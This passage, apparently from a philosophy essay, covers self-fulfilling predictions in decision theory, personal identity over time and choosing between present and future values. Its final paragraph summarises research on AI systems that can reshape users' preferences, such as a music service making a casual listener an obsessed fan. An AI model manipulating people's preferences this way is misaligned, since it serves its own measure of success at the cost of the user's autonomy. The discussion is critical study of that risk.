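I think the betting argument shows that wagers are a bad way to measure such probabilities, not that an agent can't have them. Someone lying in bed may be 95 percent sure she will get up when the alarm rings and still be deciding whether to. Levi's point about certainty is stronger, but most people are not certain that they will choose rationally.

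On a rival view, prediction is part of choosing, because a choice is a prediction that makes itself true. Suppose that at five o'clock the woman thinks the chance that she will run at seven is p. The more confident she is, the more she prepares, by eating lightly and laying out her clothes. Say that this makes running better for her than staying in by

10p − 4

If p is above 0.4, running is better, so she becomes more confident and prepares more, until she is sure she will run. If p is below 0.4, her confidence falls until she is sure she won't. At exactly 0.4 she is indifferent, but the slightest change in confidence leads her to one of these outcomes. Both are stable, and her tastes are the same in each, but running is worth 6 more than staying in when she is sure she will run and 4 less when she is sure she won't.

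Some decisions have only one stable solution, and it can be strange. Sandgren and Williamson describe Simone, who can bet on a past fact that, if it holds, determines that she won't bet. If she bets and the fact holds, she wins a car worth $10,000, and if it doesn't hold, she loses $10. Suppose she thinks she will bet exactly when the fact doesn't hold. Under CDT, betting is better whenever she is less than 99.9 percent sure that she will bet, and not betting is better when she is more sure than that. She settles at 99.9 percent, almost certain to take a bet she can only lose. In Joyce's version of CDT, she deliberates until she is indifferent in this way, but Sandgren and Williamson object that betting would still be a mistake.

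If several predictions would make themselves true, the agent should presumably adopt the best one. But to find it, the woman has to make another counterfactual comparison, between what would happen if she expected to run and what would happen if she didn't. A prediction that makes itself true also isn't necessarily a good one. The robot that is sure it will take five is right, because its certainty leads it to take five. A smoker may correctly predict that she will smoke her next cigarette and still wish she wouldn't.

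In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco (2025) proves, from assumptions shared by causal decision theorists and their critics, that three probabilities can't all be different: the probability of a state given an act, the probability that the state would result if the agent performed the act, and the probability the agent would give to that result after learning that she does perform it. Once the woman is certain that she will run, asking what would happen if she ran is the same as asking what will happen, so the difficult question is what would happen if she stayed in.

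## Whether one person persists when values change

When the woman thinks about what running would do for her, she assumes that she will be the one who is fitter next year. The pattern view similarly assumes that choices reveal a value only if they belong to one agent. If 55 women each run once in a year, their runs may fall on the same dates as hers, but that gives us no reason to think that any of them values fitness. Yet some philosophers think that an agent remains the same agent over the years partly because her choices and concerns fit together. If they are right, the pattern helps to make her the single agent that the pattern view assumes.

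The commitment view has a similar difficulty. A vow made at twenty can bind a woman of seventy only if it is her vow, and by then she may care about very different things.

### Parfit on later selves

Parfit (1973) argued in *Later selves and moral principles* that a person's identity over time consists in physical and psychological continuity. Her body persists, and memories, intentions and character traits link her earlier life to her later one. On this view, known as reductionism, no further fact, such as having the same soul, makes her the same person. Parfit compared people to nations, which exist, but whose existence amounts to their citizens living together in certain ways on their territory.

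Parfit thought the moral importance of these links varies with their strength. If they are weak enough, we may regard an old man as a different self from the youth he once was. He may then deserve less punishment for the youth's crimes, and the youth's promises may bind him less.

In *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, Ferrero (2022) discusses Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman who is a socialist when young and expects to lose his ideals as he ages. For a reductionist, once we know what the nobleman believed, remembered and wanted at each age, there is no further fact about whether one man changed his mind or a conservative replaced a socialist. We can say what he valued at twenty-five and at seventy, but there may be no answer to what he valued over his life as a whole.

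### Korsgaard's reply

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard (1989) grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time, but she argues that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent.

Korsgaard first asks what makes someone one person at a single moment. Surgeons sometimes cut the nerves that connect the two halves of a patient's brain, and one such patient tried to hug his wife with one arm and shove her away with the other. He has only one body to act with, so he has to settle the conflict, and so does anyone with competing desires. When people deliberate, they choose which desire to act on rather than waiting to see which one wins, and they treat the principle behind the choice as their own.

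Korsgaard extends the argument over time. Friendships, careers and family life take years, and nobody can carry out a plan of life without continuing as one agent. She reverses the common view that each of us leads one life because each of us is one person, writing, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." While Parfit compares a person to a nation, she compares a person to a state, which citizens create by adopting a way to settle conflicts and make decisions together.

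Korsgaard's account allows values to change a great deal. If a coward takes a drug because he wants to be brave, he has changed himself, and she thinks he can remain the same person. If a surgeon makes the same change without the coward's consent, she thinks it breaks the continuity that matters. She leaves open what to say about someone changed by a tragedy.

*Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity* (Pomona College, 1999) raises the doubt that this practical argument may rely on theoretical conclusions after all. A novelist who plans to finish her book next year has to believe that someone suitably connected to her will be there to do it, but needing such a person doesn't mean there will be one. Korsgaard can answer that the body usually supplies the connection, and that her argument concerns what a person makes of that connection.

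### Who does the unifying

A second doubt is that the reply is circular. If the continuing person adopts the plan of life, she must already exist, so the plan can't create her. If only today's self adopts it, we need to know why next year's self should carry it out. Korsgaard answers that the idea of a merely present self has no clear content, since even a trivial choice commits a person to some stretch of the future. But today's self can identify with next year's self even if next year's self doesn't identify with her in return.

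According to Ferrero, a person can form or revise an intention only in the present. He calls the short-lived centre from which she does so a "temporal self". Each temporal self must accept or reject the practical standpoint that earlier ones adopted, roughly the cares and commitments that represent where the person stands. The passage of time alone makes it possible for her to disown them.

Ferrero thinks that someone reluctant to keep her old commitments can't overcome her reluctance by telling herself, "This standpoint is mine, because it comes from my own past." "Mine" could mean that she is continuous with the person who adopted the standpoint. That is true, but continuity is compatible with enormous changes, so it doesn't determine whether she should keep her old commitments. "Mine" could also mean that she and her earlier self belong to one integrated agent, committed to holding her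 life together. But she is part of such an agent now only if she accepts the shared standpoint, and whether to accept it is what she is trying to decide.

Ferrero concludes that the unity and the shared standpoint arise together. An earlier self can only invite a later one to carry on, and by accepting, the later self both takes up the standpoint and extends the agent. Similarly, two people become married at the same moment, and neither has to be married first. (Ferrero adds that people normally accept without noticing, and that the question becomes explicit only in a crisis.)

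This answers the charge of circularity, but it means that past commitments have less authority than Korsgaard's comparison with a state suggests. If the woman disowns at seven o'clock the resolution she made at noon, she may be unwise, but she isn't wrong about who she is.

Ferrero's distinction also helps the pattern view. An observer can identify the woman's choices by following her body from day to day before looking for patterns in them, so the pattern doesn't have to determine whose choices they are. A pigeon that pecks seeds all morning also shows a pattern, though it has no idea of itself as lasting all morning. Whether the woman is integrated as well as continuous is a separate question, and the answer can be a matter of degree.

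Integration also doesn't have to last a lifetime. Suppose the nobleman changes slowly. At twenty-five he wants to give away his land and build a village school. At fifty he still wants the school but also wants to restore the family house. At seventy he cares only about the house. The man of fifty shares a project with each of the other two, who share none with each other. Ferrero thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to such partial overlaps. Two selves that share no standpoint can still bargain and cooperate, as Ainslie's successive selves do, but as separate parties.

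### Rationality at a single time

If each self has to decide afresh, perhaps rationality makes no demands on a person over time. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden defends this position for beliefs. He holds that what someone ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what she believed earlier, and that her past and future opinions have no more authority for her than other people's.

An obvious objection to Hedden's view comes from his own example of Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics all day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, whereas physicists at a conference can disagree without any of them being irrational. Hedden replies that the physicists may disagree because they have different evidence, and that if they all had the same evidence, they too would have to agree. On his account, Frank is irrational because at most times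 of day he believes something his evidence doesn't support.

Hedden's main argument uses puzzles about identity. A machine scans a traveller in New York, destroys her body, and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Suppose the traveller was 80 percent confident that a storm would come if the barometer fell, and the Los Angeles duplicate now sees it fall. A standard rule for revising beliefs says that after learning E, one's confidence in H should be

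P₁(H) = P₀(H given E)

where P₀ is one's confidence beforehand and P₁ one's confidence afterwards. If the duplicate is the traveller, the rule requires her to be 80 percent confident of a storm. If she is someone new, the rule doesn't tie her to the traveller's opinions. Hedden thinks we can work out what she should believe from her present evidence, which includes what she seems to remember, without deciding who she is.

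This is persuasive for beliefs, but values are different. Hedden can criticise Frank because Hedden thinks the same evidence always supports the same beliefs. Few people think evidence settles whether to value music or physics. Someone who switched between the two every hour might value something worthwhile each time and still never learn to play an instrument or finish an experiment. A defender of Hedden's approach can call her unfortunate, like someone with a poor memory, without calling her irrational.

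That seems too lenient to several critics. *Reasons without Persons*, the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on Hedden's later book, notes that a student who wants a degree has to choose a subject and stick to it. Hedden can say that the student has present reasons to continue in her second year, such as the courses she has already passed. But at the start, she may have only a rough plan and several equally good ways to complete it. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality requires people to fill in such plans, and that this requirement applies over time. Podgorski (2016) goes further and favours basing rationality entirely on requirements of that kind.

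If Hedden's approach extends to preferences, the woman's noon ranking has no special authority over her ranking at seven. A vow would matter only through its present effects, such as her belief that she made it or her fear of disappointing a friend. This is compatible with the view that values exist before choices, but a commitment could hardly bind someone who no longer cares about it.

### What people think makes someone the same

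Philosophers have often followed John Locke in linking identity to memory. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked whether other people also make this link. In their first experiment, 148 Americans read about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Each participant read one of five versions of what happened to Jim's mind, then rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

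| Effect of the transplant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No mental change | 2.3 |
| Can't recognise objects | 2.7 |
| Loses his memories of his life | 3.7 |
| Loses his desires | 3.7 |
| Loses his moral conscience | 4.8 |

Participants thought that losing his conscience damaged Jim's identity more than losing his memories did. But 4 was the neutral point on the scale, so on average they only leaned towards denying that he was still Jim.

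In a second experiment, 209 people considered pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much the person would change, from 0 to 100 percent. Moral traits averaged 61 percent, other personality traits 52, desires and preferences 40, memories 39 and perception 38. Ratings varied widely within some categories. Losing traumatic memories scored 66 percent, compared with 22 for losing memories of commuting. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69 percent, compared with 19 for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that memories matter to people largely because they are connected to moral and social life.

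These scenarios are far-fetched, so 79 people in a later experiment imagined meeting a friend they had last seen 40 years ago, when he was 25. Moral changes again had the largest effect on his perceived identity, averaging 62 percent. Participants thought his identity would change much more if he had become cruel (71 percent) than if his childhood memories had faded (49 percent).

Some values did not have this effect. In the pill experiment, losing the desire to eat healthily scored 44 percent, and losing the wish to be a doctor scored 36 percent. Based on these results, the woman could probably stop caring about fitness without seeming like someone else.

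Later work supports the basic finding but complicates it. *Putting your money where your self is* reports that moral change also strongly influenced judgements about the identity of real patients with neurodegenerative diseases. It adds that the line between moral and other traits is unclear. For example, Strohminger and Nichols counted conscientiousness as moral, though psychologists usually treat it as a personality trait. *Investigating the Moral Self* found that people with more psychopathic traits gave moral change less extra weight, or none. *The Aesthetic Self* found that changes in taste in music and art can matter about as much as moral changes when each participant considers only one change. Some of the gap between morality and taste may therefore come from asking people to rate many traits side by side.

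The experiments are good evidence that people connect who someone is with what he values, and give his morals particular weight. Strohminger and Nichols say they are studying what people think about identity, not what identity is. Even as evidence of what people think, the ratings are ambiguous. A wife who says her husband came back from the war a different man may mean only that he has changed terribly. She probably still expects him to remember their wedding and pay his old debts. The experiments also don't test Korsgaard's claim that it matters who starts a change. To test it, researchers could describe the same loss of conscience twice, once as something Jim sought and once as something a surgeon imposed on him.

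### Choosing to have different values

People sometimes know that a choice is likely to change what they value. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives the examples of adopting a child and moving to a country with different values. Edna Ullmann-Margalit called these "big decisions". L. A. Paul calls the resulting experiences "personally transformative" when they change a person's values.

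According to decision theory, people should normally act on their beliefs and values. But a man who would now rather stay childless may expect to value his child above almost everything else if he has one. He then has to decide whether to act on the values he has now or the ones he expects to have as a father.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes several cases that cast doubt on simple answers, such as choosing whatever one will later be glad to have chosen. Cheragh has a novel in mind that meets her present literary standards. Writing it will raise her standards and make her wish she hadn't, but if she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty, but the risk will be gone in three months. If she conceives now,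 she will probably love that child and be glad she didn't wait, but that hardly seems to justify conceiving now.

Another simple answer is to use present values only. Fernando can sign an irreversible agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, though he expects to prefer, once he retires, to leave the money to his children. If only his present values count, he should sign. But when he retires, he will disagree with the agreement and still be bound by it, and nothing in the example suggests that he will be confused or badly informed.

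Callard describes how people can set out to acquire a value they only partly grasp, which avoids a choice between two finished sets of values. She calls this aspiration, a "distinctive form of agency directed at the acquisition of values". A man who is unsure about parenthood might look after his niece at weekends, find that he enjoys teaching her to swim, and begin to see what parents care about. Each step gives him a slightly better idea of the value he is acquiring, so he is neither judging parenthood by his old values nor leaping into new ones. If he eventually becomes a devoted father, Korsgaard can also say that he changed himself.

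Callard's reply convincingly describes how people acquire many of their values, and it suggests that a value need not come from a single act of will of the kind Chang describes. But it is less helpful for changes that nobody aims at. Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters, is choosing between conservation work and police work. She expects that police work would make her value conformity more, though she has no particular wish for that change. She still has to decide how much weight to give the values she would have as a police officer.

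### Weighing one's selves

Pettigrew proposes that someone in this position think of herself as a collective of past, present and future selves. Her present self decides for the whole collective until the next self takes over. Because her decision affects her future selves, she owes their values some weight, though perhaps less than she gives her present values. She may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for her. Pettigrew thinks these duties still leave her much freedom to choose the exact weights.

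Suppose a woman now values a childless life at 8 and parenthood at 4. If she has a child, her later self will value parenthood at 9. If she doesn't, her later self will have the same values as her present self. Let w be the weight given to her present self's values and 1 − w the weight given to her later self's.

Childless life: 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8

Parenthood: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

She should have the child only if w, her present self's share of the total weight, is below 0.2. If she weighs her present and future selves equally, w is 0.5 and she should stay childless. But if she gives this year the same weight as each of the next forty, w is about 0.02 and she should have the child.

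She also can't be sure that her values will change. If the chance is c, and otherwise she will go on giving parenthood 4, parenthood wins only if

c × (1 − w) > 0.8

With a 90 percent chance of change, w has to be below about 0.11. If the chance is 80 percent or less, no weights favour parenthood.

Giving weight to a past self can instead favour parenthood. Suppose that at twenty-five she longed for children and gave up years of holidays to buy a family house, and that her past self gave parenthood 10 and a childless life 3. If that self gets a weight of 0.1, and her values are certain to change if she has a child, a childless life scores 7.5 and parenthood scores 9.1 − 5w, where w is her present self's weight. Parenthood then scores higher if w is below 0.32, a looser limit than when her past self has no weight.

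All of this assumes that her selves' utilities share a scale, so that a later 9 is more than a present 8. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't provide such a scale, because doubling one self's utilities leaves that self's preferences unchanged. If we double the utilities of her later self as a parent, parenthood gets 18 and wins whenever w is below about 0.71. We could instead give each self's best outcome 1 and its worst 0, but then parenthood could never win if these two lives are the only outcomes. A childless life would score 1 and parenthood 1 − w, so they would tie only if her present self had no weight.

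Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether such comparisons are possible. A mother may remember how much she used to enjoy free evenings and judge that her daughter matters more to her now than those evenings did then. Such memories make rough comparisons reasonable, but they hardly justify a distinction as fine as the one between 8 and 9, on which her decision depends.

Another question is why her future selves should count in a way that other people don't. Her choice affects them, but that doesn't set them apart, because it also affects her partner and parents. Ferrero can say that an integrated agent may accept a loss now for a larger benefit later, whereas imposing a loss on one person to benefit another needs a special justification. But if the woman doesn't identify with the parent she would become, Pettigrew's comparison with a moral duty to someone else fits her better.

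The same questions arise when someone else influences a person's values. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model an AI system that serves a person whose preferences it can change. In their model, the value of an event depends on the preferences by which the person judges it. A music service, for example, might turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan and then satisfy the fan's new preferences very well. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of serving the person well, and find that each either can allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, explain that one cautious rule accepts only policies at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences, and would probably often recommend doing nothing. They propose several limits on how a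 system may change people, including that a person should approve of the whole course of events by the preferences she has at the end. The obsessed fan might well approve, so that requirement alone can't rule out manipulation.
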